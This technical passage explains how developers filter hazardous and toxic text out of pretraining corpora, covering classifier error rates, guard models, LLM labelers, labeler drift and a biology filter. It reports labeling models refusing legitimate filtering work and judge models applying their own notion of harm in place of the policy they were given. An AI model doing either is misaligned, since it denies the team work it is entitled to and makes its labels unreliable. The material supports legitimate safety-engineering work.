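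Both recall figures measure agreement with another language model's labels. Mendu and colleagues checked their GPT-4o labeler against the two reviewers and found that it caught 79% of the toxic pages with 87% precision. HarmFormer therefore learned from labels that missed about a fifth of what the reviewers considered toxic. Its recall varies by subject, from 88% for sexual content to 44% for hate and violence. Many of its errors involve pages that report a hateful act without endorsing it.

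Maini and colleagues note that developers of recent pretraining corpora have relied on a toxicity classifier from 2019, and that the developers of the Pile, an earlier public corpus, used a profanity checker. In their test, the profanity checker flagged only 9% of the web pages that had a severity of 3 or more.

### Feeding web pages to a chat guard

Qwen3Guard is instructed to assess either a user's latest message or a chatbot's reply, so a team filtering web pages has to present each page as one or the other. Its policy covers risky topics and attempts to obtain harmful answers in messages, and harmful information or advice in replies. Presenting the page as a reply is probably closer to what a knowledge filter needs, but the team should try both on a labeled sample.

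Maini and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on web pages, which are outside its usual setting. It flagged 10% of the pages with a severity of 1 or more and 26% of those with a severity of 3 or more, so a team using it to remove those pages would have kept most of them. Mendu and colleagues measured its recall at 81% on the short texts in the 2022 set. Some of the gap between the two results reflects disagreement about what counts as harmful, since Llama Guard has no particular reason to flag mild swearing or a passing mention of a gun.

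Classifiers are also more likely to wrongly flag long harmless documents. The usual approach is to split a document into chunks, score each one and keep the highest score, as Maini and colleagues did, so each extra chunk adds another chance of a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 18% of harmless 20-chunk documents. Errors within a document tend to be correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but the classifier will still wrongly flag long reports and books more often than short posts. A chunk may also lack the context that makes it harmless, such as the opening of an article that explains why it quotes a threat.

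The guard also applies its maker's policy. In Qwen Team's results, the same 8B model scores very differently depending on how it treats controversial texts. On Aegis, a benchmark with a broad definition of harm, it scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On the more permissive 2022 set, it scores 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. On Qwen Team's own Chinese test of politically sensitive prompts, Qwen3Guard scores 88.6 in strict mode and Llama Guard 3 scores 19.8. That gap reflects whose idea of sensitive content the test follows more than which model is better.

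For hazardous knowledge, the bigger problem is that these categories mostly describe hostile, sexual or criminal content, while a paper on how a virus spreads is polite, technical and legal. Qwen3Guard's violence category covers instructions for making weapons, but it also covers depictions of violence, so a war novel fits it more obviously than a virology paper does. HarmFormer can be even less suitable. Mendu and colleagues cite ethical hacking tutorials as an example of topical material worth preserving because it is well-intentioned, but a filter for hacking knowledge would have to remove them. A high score on a toxicity benchmark is therefore no evidence that a classifier can find dangerous biology or chemistry.

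Accuracy also varies by language. On a multilingual set of toxic prompts, Qwen Team reports that WildGuard, another open guard, has an F1 of 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic. Llama Guard 4 drops from 66.4 on English replies to 46.8 on Arabic ones. Qwen3Guard's scores are much closer in strict mode, at 92.1 for English prompts and 88.4 for Arabic. In loose mode they fall to 74.8 and 43.5, so a team that chose this mode after testing only in English would badly overestimate how well the filter handles Arabic.

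### Why a good classifier removes mostly harmless documents

The earlier example of a million documents, 1,000 of them unwanted, used a classifier with 90% recall that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless documents. Suppose the team picks a more sensitive classifier, with 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 2%. In the same corpus, it catches 950 unwanted documents, misses 50, and wrongly flags 19,980 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 950 out of 20,930, or about 4.5%.

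This classifier catches 50 more hazardous documents than the earlier one but also removes 9,990 more harmless ones, about 200 for each additional hazardous document caught.

The developer could truthfully advertise an F1 of about 96 for the same classifier by testing it on 1,000 hazardous and 1,000 harmless documents, where it would catch 950 of the hazardous ones and raise only 20 false alarms. On the million-document corpus, its F1 is about 9. HarmFormer's published precision of 88% needs the same caution, because Mendu and colleagues deliberately left out many safe pages to balance their data.

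Classifiers have higher precision on broad categories of harm because those categories are more common. Using their GPT-4o labeler, Mendu and colleagues estimated that 4.1% of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, were toxic. The shares were 2.1% for C4 and 3.9% for FineWeb, two corpora made by cleaning Common Crawl. At a base rate of 4%, the classifier with 95% recall and a 2% false positive rate would have a precision of about 66%. A narrow category such as weapons-relevant biology is likely to be much rarer.

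A fast classifier can be useful if a more accurate method checks what it flags. The 20,930 flagged documents are 2% of the corpus, few enough for a slower model to reread. If the second check confirmed 95% of the hazardous documents among them and 5% of the harmless ones, the team would remove about 900 hazardous documents and 1,000 harmless ones. Precision would rise to about 47%, but the filter would miss nearly 50 more hazardous documents. The second check would probably do somewhat worse than this, because documents that fooled one classifier tend to be confusing. It also cannot catch hazardous documents that the first classifier missed.

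### The SafeLM classifier on a large corpus

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) ran the SafeLM classifier over about 1.15 trillion tokens from the Dolma 3 corpus. This took 579 hours of processing on GH200 chips, much less compute than training on that much text would take. The classifier gave 77.4% of documents a score of 0. The paper counts scores of 3 or higher as harmful, and 4.7% of documents fell in that range, including 1.0% with the top score of 5, or "severe".

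They then had Claude Opus 4.6, a general language model from Anthropic, rescore a sample of the flagged documents. Of 975 documents that the SafeLM classifier had called severe, Claude rated only 2.7% as severe. It scored 61% at 0 or 1, which means essentially benign. Typical false positives were website ownership records, pages with words associated with piracy, spam written for search engines, source code, and safety data sheets, which list the hazards of chemicals and how to handle them safely.

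The 2.7% figure counts only the documents to which Claude also gave the top score. A filter that removes everything scored 3 or higher would also be right to remove the documents Claude rescored as a 3 or 4, so its precision is higher than 2.7%. It is still low, because documents that the classifier scored at exactly 3 make up more than half of what the filter removes, and Claude scored 85% of them below 3. Claude is not a human expert, and a different judge might have drawn the lines elsewhere, but disagreement over borderline cases would hardly explain so many benign documents with the top score.

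How Maini and colleagues trained the classifier helps explain the result. They prioritized recall, so for their larger models they weighted errors on unsafe examples 100 times as heavily as errors on safe ones, which encourages a classifier to flag text when in doubt. Toxic posts and comments also made up nearly a quarter of the training mix, a far larger share than severe material has in an ordinary corpus. The mix consisted of web pages, forum posts, comments and short toxic statements, with no separate collection of source code to teach the classifier that code is usually harmless.

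Low precision did little damage to Minder and colleagues' project because they were adding short moral reflections to the flagged documents. A false positive only put a reflection on a harmless page. A team that deletes flagged documents would lose the page.

The audit cannot measure how much harmful text the classifier missed, because Minder and colleagues drew both samples from documents with scores of 3 or higher, and every false negative scores below that threshold. They found that only 3 of 1,000 documents with scores of 3 or 4 deserved a 5, but this shows only that the classifier seldom understates the severity of documents it flags. In a corpus of a million documents with the same spread of scores, about 953,000 would fall below the threshold. If one in a thousand of those were harmful, the filter would miss about 953 harmful documents without any effect on the audit's results.

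Maini and colleagues provide the best available estimate of the misses. They report 66% recall for pages with a severity of 3 or more, so about a third of those pages were missed. The test used ordinary web pages and GPT-4o-mini's labels, so the share may differ in another corpus.

### Whose harmless text gets removed

False positives are more common for some writers and subjects than for others. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge and colleagues found that the blocklist used to filter C4 disproportionately removed text in minority dialects and text about minority groups. A blocklist removes text containing a banned word whether the word is used as an insult, in a discussion of sexuality, or in the ordinary speech of a community whose outsiders use it as a slur. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu and colleagues found a similar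 bias in toxicity classifiers. If "gay" appears mostly in abusive training examples, a classifier may learn to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse.

Developers of newer classifiers have tried to reduce this reliance on single words. The Qwen Team wrote pairs of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording, such as requests for how to make a cake and how to make a bomb. HarmFormer has a topical label for news and educational text about hatred, which separates it from toxic text. This has only partly worked, since HarmFormer's precision for hate and violence is 59%, and misclassifying pages that report on hateful acts is still a typical error. Many of these pages are probably about the same minority groups whose text the older filters removed.

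There is less evidence of progress on dialects. Qwen Team reports its multilingual results by language, and Mendu and colleagues report theirs by type of harm, but neither shows how often a classifier wrongly flags dialects such as African American English. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard for social bias, with good results, but that test checks whether a model answers questions with stereotypes, not which documents it would remove.

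The SafeLM classifier may have learned to treat casual or nonstandard English as a sign of unsafe content, because the informal writing in its training data came largely from toxic comments and forum posts, while most of its safe examples came from ordinary web pages. Nobody has shown that it did, but a team can easily check by running the classifier on harmless text from several communities and comparing how much of each community's text it would remove.

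## Language models as labelers, and how their labels drift

A ready-made classifier applies its maker's policy. A team that wants to apply its own policy can give a general language model the written policy and a document, and ask which category the document belongs to. A model strong enough to do this well costs too much to run over a large corpus, so developers usually have it label a sample and then train a cheaper classifier on the labels.

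### Labeling a sample and training a small classifier

The team first turns its policy into a prompt, with definitions, borderline examples and the permitted labels. It runs the prompt on a gold set, compares the model's labels with the human ones, and revises the prompt to reduce the disagreements. Once the errors are acceptable, the model labels a larger sample, often tens or hundreds of thousands of documents. The team trains a small classifier to reproduce those labels, a step known as distillation, and runs it over the whole corpus. The SafeLM classifier and HarmFormer were both trained this way.

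In experiments that used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, Rathi and Radford had Claude Sonnet 4 label 128,000 documents, about three quarters of them academic papers and the rest web pages. They then trained a simple classifier on the internal representations of a language model with 224 million parameters. On web pages it had not seen, the classifier reproduced Claude's labels with an F1 of 0.941, where 1 is perfect. In a related task, labeling individual tokens, small models that they had pretrained on educational and medical text beat every public model they tried. The best public model was ModernBERT-large, which is a reasonable starting point for a team that cannot pretrain its own.

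A distilled classifier can inherit its labeler's mistakes. When Rathi and Radford randomly reversed some of their filter's decisions, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They also trained a larger classifier on labels from a weaker one. The larger classifier was more accurate than the weaker one at classifying single tokens, but less accurate at classifying whole documents. Distillation is therefore unlikely to correct a poor labeler's errors when a team filters by document. The team can compensate by lowering the threshold for removing text. Rathi and Radford found that this works if the model trains on enough of the remaining data, though aggressive filtering weakened their models overall.

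### What labeling costs

OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, $2 for GPT-6 Sol and $0.10 for GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic's price list implies $8 for Claude Fable 5.2. The table shows the cost of having each model read collections of different sizes, at an average of 1,000 tokens per document.

| Model | 100,000 documents | 1 million documents | 1 billion documents |
|---|---|---|---|
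| GPT-6 Astra | $1,000 | $10,000 | $10 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $800 | $8,000 | $8 million |
| GPT-6 Sol | $200 | $2,000 | $2 million |
| GPT-6 Luna | $10 | $100 | $100,000 |

A billion such documents contain a trillion tokens, about as many as the corpus that Minder and colleagues labeled with the SafeLM classifier. That run took 579 hours of chip time, which would cost under $3,000 even at $5 an hour.

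The table leaves out the cost of sending the policy and the cost of the model's output. The team has to send its policy with every document, and a 2,000-token policy would triple the input. Providers charge less for text repeated across requests, and at Astra's reduced rate of $1 per million tokens the policy adds about $200 to the smallest job. Output is more expensive, at $50 per million tokens. A one-word label costs almost nothing, but if the model reasons for 500 tokens about each of 100,000 documents, the reasoning costs $2,500, more than reading the documents. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, jobs that can wait for batch processing cost half the standard rate.

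A strong model can therefore label all of a fine-tuning dataset or a modest specialized collection, so the team may not need a distilled classifier for these. For a pretraining corpus, it can label only a sample. A well-funded team could afford to run one of the cheapest hosted models, such as Luna, over a trillion tokens, but it would need evidence that the model labels the team's category well.

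### Anthropic's comparison of six methods

The most expensive labeler does not always produce the best filter. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (August 2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues reported Anthropic's attempt to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They compared six ways of finding this information.

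| Method | How it scores a document | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model learns from labeled harmful and harmless text | Moderate |
| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet applies a written policy (they tried two policies) | High |
| Holdout loss, fine-tuned | A model trained on harmful documents predicts the text much better than an ordinary model does | High |
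| Holdout loss, prompted | The same comparison, with harmful documents placed in the prompt instead | High |
| fastText | A simple classifier learns from words and pairs of adjacent words | Very low |
| Named entities | A program measures how densely listed names occur | Lowest |

Language models wrote the test documents because no labeled ones were available. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge. A "helpful-only" version of the same model, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests, produced the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions.

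The prompted classifier had the highest F1 on these synthetic documents, at 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. Chen and colleagues left the named-entity list out of this comparison because they designed it to catch only certain harms.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues scanned it with the fine-tuned classifier. They tested this classifier alone, with the named-entity list flagging documents in parallel, and with the prompted classifier as a second step. They judged each filter by pretraining pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples.

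The named-entity list did not consistently help. Adding the prompted classifier made the filter ineffective, and the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on WMDP than the model trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones the prompted classifier had labeled well. They also suspect that a prompt may not capture a subtle definition of harm as well as training on labeled examples does.

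Both explanations are plausible. The test documents were also a weak test, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was judging text that versions of itself had written as direct answers to exam questions. A real paper may give the same information in a methods section and never mention a weapon. If the second step reread only what the first had flagged, as its cost suggests, it may have returned many hazardous documents to the training data. A team that adds a second check should measure how often it clears hazardous documents.

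The fine-tuned classifier alone gave the best result. At the chosen threshold, WMDP accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (±0.4 points each). Guessing scores 25%, so the margin over chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, science, prose or code at that threshold. Mathematics results were noisier, with losses at some thresholds and gains at others. The unfiltered model already scored close to chance, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the filter would affect a model that answers most of the questions correctly.

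Chen and colleagues also read a sample of the documents the classifier had flagged and judged that these contained the information they wanted to remove. Like the audit of the SafeLM classifier, this check is evidence of the filter's precision but not of its recall. The remaining margin over chance might come from documents the classifier missed, from related science the researchers meant to keep, or both.

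### When the labeling model refuses

Anthropic could use its own helpful-only model, but outsiders generally don't have access to one. A commercial provider's model may refuse to write weapons-related text, and the provider may block the request or suspend the account.

A small team can avoid much of this by never asking a model to write harmful text. Labeling requires only a short answer about an existing document. For training examples, the team can use real documents, such as the papers the WMDP team sorted. Using real documents also avoids the mismatch that may have misled Anthropic's researchers. If a hosted model refuses even to label, the team can ask the provider for vetted access or run an open-weight labeler such as gpt-oss-safeguard on its own machines.

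Open-weight models sometimes refuse too, but a filtering team that has the weights can restrict the output to the permitted labels or read the probability the model assigns to each one. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* uses the second method to keep refusals out of its knowledge test. With either method, a filtering team doesn't need to remove the model's tendency to refuse, which would leave it with a tool for writing the text it is trying to remove.

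Any remaining refusals need their own label. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 hazardous documents and the labeler refuses to label 200 documents, 180 of them hazardous. If the team's software discards failed requests, the small classifier is trained without 18% of the hazardous examples, probably the most explicit ones. If the software records refusals as harmless, the classifier learns to keep documents like these. The team should set refused documents aside, have someone competent read a few, and remove the rest by default.

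### The labeler's own idea of harm

A labeler can also accept the task but apply the wrong policy without any indication that it has done so. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested this with 13 models, including three built for safety work. They asked each model to classify users' requests under a standard safety policy, under no policy, and under two altered policies. One altered policy counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other counted every mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, even a request for help.

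Removing the standard policy barely changed accuracy, which suggests the models mostly used standards from their own training. Under the altered policies, more than 15% of the labels on a multilingual test set should have changed, but on average the models changed about 5%. The models could follow an unfamiliar rule unrelated to safety. When the policy declared only ball sports unsafe, most of them classified every example correctly, although the Claude models and one small model, Tiny Aya, misclassified 15% to 45% of the genuinely harmful examples.

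This matters for a knowledge filter because its policy will often conflict with a model's usual idea of harm. The policy may require removing a courteous virology paper and keeping an angry forum post. Alloula and colleagues found a simple partial remedy. When they kept the altered definitions but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed all mention of safety, the models changed more than twice as many labels. They studied requests and chatbot replies rather than web pages, but the change is easy to try on a gold set. A team can also run its prompt with the policy deleted. If the labels hardly change, the policy is probably having little effect.

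### Changes by the provider

A language model can label the same document differently from one month to the next, a problem known as labeler drift. The most obvious cause is that the provider has changed the model. A small classifier that the team has already trained is unaffected because its parameters are fixed, but the change matters if the team labels its sample over several weeks, adds categories later, or retrains the classifier for a new corpus. If the model changes partway through labeling, the classifier learns a mixture of two standards.

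In an early measurement of drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of the same 1,000 numbers was prime. Half of them were. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51% because the June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite. Over the same period, GPT-3.5 improved from 50% to 76%. GPT-4 also answered fewer sensitive questions in June, so a labeler's refusal rate can drift along with its labels.

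Those models are long obsolete, but providers still revise models under unchanged names. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held long conversations with ChatGPT models about delusions and conspiracy theories. When they repeated the test two months later through the same "latest" endpoint in OpenAI's API, the balance of harmful and helpful behavior had reversed. They studied conversation rather than labeling, but for either task a dated version, where the provider offers one, is safer than an endpoint that always serves the newest version.

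Such changes have affected Google's Perspective API, the moderation service that Mendu and colleagues tested on web pages. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored about 99,000 text fragments that other researchers had scored before September 2020. At the same threshold of 0.5, the number of fragments classed as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, so a developer who reran an old filter with unchanged settings would have removed just over half as many.

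Perspective will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* from Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it. Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration and set February 2026 as the deadline for new access requests. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 29 papers that had used Perspective to filter training data. They complain that Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a record of changes, and that the service scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation didn't mention. After the shutdown nobody will be able to reproduce those filters, but Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, so others can compare a replacement with the original.

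### Changes in the prompt

A team can cause as much drift itself by rewording its prompt. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 prompts using the same definition of harm and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 apply each of them to the same chatbot replies. Some prompts asked for a claim-by-claim analysis and others for an overall judgment, and some gave Claude an expert persona. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies labeled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Results differed by up to 20.1 points even between prompts that had the same structure and framing and differed only in wording. The strictest prompts included those that called Claude a "seasoned content safety specialist" rather than a "senior AI safety evaluator".

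The share of replies labeled harmful varied across prompts by 39.6 percentage points for copyright but only 4.3 for chemical and biological weapons. Even 4.3 points is a large variation for a weapons filter, because the average share in that category was only 5.5%. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment shows that the prompts produce different labels but not which labels are right.

In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), GPT-4o mini's accuracy on social science texts ranged from 63% to 81% across prompts with the same meaning. A team that tries dozens of prompts and keeps the one that scores best on the gold set would need fresh documents to test it, because its lead may be due to luck. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) shows how misleading such a search can be. In 94.4% of cases where two groups of texts did not really differ, at least one combination of model and prompt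 produced a statistically significant difference.

### Changes in the corpus

Labels can also become less accurate when the documents change, even if the model and prompt stay the same. A team might check its labeler on web pages and then use it on textbooks, fiction or another language. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite chatbot replies as bullet points, news reports or stories. Human labels for the rewritten replies matched the original labels almost perfectly, but several safety-judge models passed more of the harmful replies when they were written as stories. A gold set made of scientific papers would not expose this weakness.

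Vocabulary also changes. Alloula and colleagues assembled 194 prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024, when the judges' training data mostly ended. Adding a short explanation of the new term raised average F1 by 0.06, although some models did not improve. A glossary in the prompt is therefore a simple fix for new code words, if someone on the team knows them.

*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) found that when DeepSeek-V3 labeled the same texts repeatedly, it was less consistent on rare labels than on common ones. Hazardous documents are rare in almost any corpus, so a labeler's overall consistency probably overstates its consistency on them.

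### Changes of mind

The criteria of the people who write the policy also drift. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched users grade language model outputs. The users needed criteria before they could grade, but they discovered many of their criteria only by grading, an effect the paper calls criteria drift. One participant knowingly gave a bad grade to stay consistent with earlier ones.

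A reviewer might read 50 laboratory protocols, decide that ordinary cell culture is harmless, and relax the rule. The first 50 labels then follow a stricter policy than the next 50. The revision may be an improvement, or the reviewer may have adapted to a run of similar documents. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises this doubt about people and language models, after some participants narrowed their criteria as they looked at particular outputs. Reading documents from varied sources in random order reduces the risk. When the policy changes, the team should give it a new version number and relabel the earlier documents, including the gold set.

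### How a small drift changes the filter

Suppose a classifier filters the earlier corpus of a million documents, 1,000 of them unwanted. It has 90% recall and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. The labeling model or the prompt then changes, and the team retrains the classifier on the new labels. If the new labels are stricter, the classifier might wrongly flag 3% of harmless documents. If they are more lenient toward hazardous text, recall might fall to 80%.

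| | Original labels | False-positive rate rises to 3% | Recall falls to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted documents removed | 900 | 900 | 800 |
| Harmless documents removed | 9,990 | 29,970 | 9,990 |
| Total removed | 10,890 | 30,870 | 10,790 |
| Unwanted documents kept | 100 | 100 | 200 |

When the false-positive rate drifts up by two points, the number of documents removed nearly triples. The fall in recall is more dangerous because it doubles the number of hazardous documents left in the training data, and it is much harder to notice because the total removed changes by less than 1%.

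Simple agreement would miss even the first change. If the stricter classifier still flags everything that the original flagged, the two agree on 98% of the corpus. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for comparing labelers, corrects for the agreement that two labelers would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Both classifiers pass nearly every document, so they would agree on 95.9% of documents by chance, and κ is only about 0.51. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) recommends human review or a redesign when κ falls below 0.4, so a filter that removes three times as many documents as before would pass.

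Kappa also depends on which documents the team compares. On a gold set of 500 unwanted and 500 harmless documents, the stricter classifier would flag only about 10 more, and κ would be 0.98. The team also needs a random sample of the corpus. In a sample of 5,000 documents, the number flagged would rise from about 54 to about 154, and the team could see this change without anyone labeling the documents.

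### Keeping labels comparable

The surest protection against a provider's changes is to use an open-weight model and keep a copy of its parameters, but its labels can still vary between runs. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes a test in which seven open models labeled the same texts ten times with random sampling switched on. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B changed their labels most often, while the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models changed theirs much less. Switching off random sampling helps, but Camuffo and colleagues warn that different hardware, batch sizes or numerical precision can still change the label in close cases.

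The team therefore has to know how much its labels vary when nothing has changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends first comparing two runs of the same model. Kaplan studies changes in a model's behavior, but the procedure works equally well for a labeler. The team runs the unchanged labeler twice on its gold set and random sample. After any change to the model, prompt or settings, it labels both sets again and looks for a difference clearly larger than the one between the first two runs.

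A finding that recall hasn't changed is reliable only if the gold set contains enough unwanted documents. With 50, a recall near 90% has a standard error of about four points, so a real drop of five points could easily go unnoticed. With 200, the standard error is about two points. In Kaplan's tests, most of the noise came from the model under test rather than the model judging its answers, so adding questions helped more than a better judge would have.

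Freezing the gold set means keeping its documents and human labels fixed between policy versions. If the labeler changes, Pozzobon and colleagues' advice for public benchmarks also applies. They recommend rescoring the control set and, if its scores have moved, rescoring everything scored earlier. For a distilled classifier, this means relabeling the sample and retraining, which costs hundreds or thousands of dollars at current prices. Camuffo and colleagues also suggest using at least three differently worded prompts and combining the answers. Using three triples the cost of labeling the sample but makes the result depend less on any one wording.

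The team should store every label with the document's identifier, the exact prompt and policy version, the model version, the date, and settings such as how long the model may reason. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends recording the prompt and model version because hosted models may change without notice. Stored labels remain usable after a provider withdraws the model, but comparing the old labeler with its replacement on new documents requires both to be running. Teams still filtering with Perspective have until December 31, 2026 to make that comparison.

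## A biology filter built from public parts

In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues combined a blocklist, a small classifier and a language model used as a labeler. They searched about 500 million documents for biothreat proxy knowledge, the kind that WMDP-Bio tests, and pretrained language models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the text. One of the ten team members, Kyle O'Brien, led both the filtering and the pretraining. The project is the closest public example of a small team filtering a whole corpus, but few small teams have EleutherAI's pretraining experience or could raise as much money.

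### Papers that experts had already sorted

The project depended on two collections of scientific papers that the WMDP team had released with its benchmark. The "forget" set has 24,453 papers containing proxy knowledge, including those used to write the benchmark's questions. The "retain" set has 66,360 papers on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues note that researchers have to apply for access to the forget set.

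These collections largely replaced a detailed rule. O'Brien's team did not have to work out which parts of virology are hazardous, because it had thousands of examples of both hazardous and non-hazardous material. But it could not see exactly how the WMDP team had separated the two, because the WMDP team did not publish the keyword list it used to keep hazardous topics out of the retain set or disclose which papers each question came from.

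### Building the blocklist

O'Brien and colleagues held back some papers for tuning and testing, which left 15,231 from the forget set. They used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to extract technical terms from each paper that would rarely appear in ordinary writing. They then asked Llama whether each term, on its own, was relevant to biological risk. They also required at least 40% of a term's occurrences to be in papers with proxy knowledge, a threshold they chose by trying several values on the held-back papers. The final list had 6,178 terms.

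Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the corpus without further checks. Documents with two or more made up 8.42% of the pretraining corpus and 9.36% of the annealing corpus. Depending on the version of the filter, the team either deleted these documents or passed them to the classifier. Requiring two terms spares some documents that mention a disease only in passing, but many terms on the list are common laboratory vocabulary, so the blocklist still flags a lot of harmless biology.

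### Training the classifier

For the classifier, the team fine-tuned ModernBERT-large on 198,184 documents.

| Source of the training documents | With proxy knowledge | Without | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents labeled by the WMDP team | 15,231 | 59,041 | 74,272 |
| Rewritten versions of papers | 45,801 | 18,575 | 64,376 |
| Web pages labeled by Llama | 6,485 | 53,051 | 59,536 |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 | 198,184 |

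Nearly all the WMDP documents were scientific papers, but the same knowledge might appear on the web in other forms, so the team used a Llama model to rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles. They put all versions of a paper in the same data split so that the classifier was never tested on a paper it had seen in another form during training.

Llama 3.3 70B labeled about 75,000 web pages that the blocklist had flagged, following a written policy in its prompt. The policy was to label borderline documents as proxy knowledge and to favor that label for technical text about COVID-19. The team tuned the prompt on held-back documents but did not report any human check of the web labels. However, about 90% of the classifier's positive examples of proxy knowledge were papers from the forget set or rewritten versions of them, so the web labels supplied only a small part.

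The classifier scores long documents in chunks. The team set the threshold at a probability of only 0.0105, so a single chunk scored as 98% likely to be harmless was enough to remove a whole document. They chose this value because it removed about 5% of the annealing documents. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2.02% of them and 0.94% of the pretraining documents. The team released a model trained with the 0.5 threshold but left it out of their comparison of filters, so the comparison does not show whether such a low threshold was necessary.

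A team without biologists can choose a threshold by deciding how much text it is willing to lose. This method does not measure how many unwanted documents remain.

### What the blocklist's 98% recall measures

The blocklist had a recall of 98.2% and a precision of 44.0% on a test set of WMDP documents, rewritten papers and web pages. O'Brien and colleagues conclude from this that the filter probably caught the vast majority of proxy documents. The result supports that conclusion for scientific papers but not for the web.

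Llama had labeled only web pages that the blocklist had already flagged, so every web page in the test counted as flagged, whether or not it should have been. The approximate counts below follow from the published percentages and the size of the test set.

| Test documents | With proxy knowledge | Flagged | Without | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP documents and rewritten papers | 9,782 | 9,590 | 12,884 | 6,860 |
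| Web pages | 1,027 | 1,027 | 6,637 | 6,637 |
| Total | 10,809 | 10,620 | 19,521 | 13,500 |

The blocklist has perfect recall on the web pages by construction, because the test included only pages it would catch. This excluded any page that explained a laboratory method in plain words with only one listed term, and any page in another language that used the local names. The 98% figure therefore measures how well terms taken from one group of papers can be used to identify other papers of the same kind and rewritten versions of them.

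The blocklist passed about 375 million pretraining documents without further checks. If one in 10,000 contained proxy knowledge, the filter would have missed about 37,500. A team could look for such misses by having a language model label 100,000 randomly chosen documents that the blocklist had passed. At that rate, the sample would contain about ten misses. Having the model read the sample would cost between $10 and $1,000 at the prices given earlier, not counting the policy and the output, and someone would still have to check the labels.

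The 44% precision also depends on the mix of documents in the test. Llama classified only about 11% of the 75,000 flagged web pages as containing proxy knowledge. If those pages were typical, nearly nine in ten web documents flagged by the blocklist were harmless, even with doubtful cases treated as hazardous.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they never measured the filter's accuracy on the real corpus, because labeling enough documents would have been too much work. They argue that recall must have been high enough, since the filtered models scored so much lower on WMDP-Bio. That argument is fair for the material WMDP-Bio covers, but it doesn't establish that the filter removed hazardous facts the benchmark doesn't cover.

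The team looked at a few randomly chosen documents that both the blocklist and the classifier had flagged. Some were biomedical papers, such as a study of gene regulation in patients with hepatitis B. Others were a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament canceled because of COVID-19, a news story about oil prices, a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering, and an exercise in translating sentences into French. The team suspects that the classifier wrongly flagged translations because it was trained only on English text. A developer building a general model may not need these documents, but one building a hospital assistant would probably want the hepatitis study.

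### What the project cost

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that building the filter and running both steps over the whole corpus took less than 1% of the computation needed to train one model. They measured computation in floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that chips perform. Rewriting papers took about half of the filter's total, and training the classifier took 2%.

The filter seems to need much more machine time. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours.

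| | Filter | One training run | Filter as a share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations | 2.62 × 10²⁰ | 3.14 × 10²² | 0.8% |
| H100-hours | 2,880 | 15,632 | 18% |

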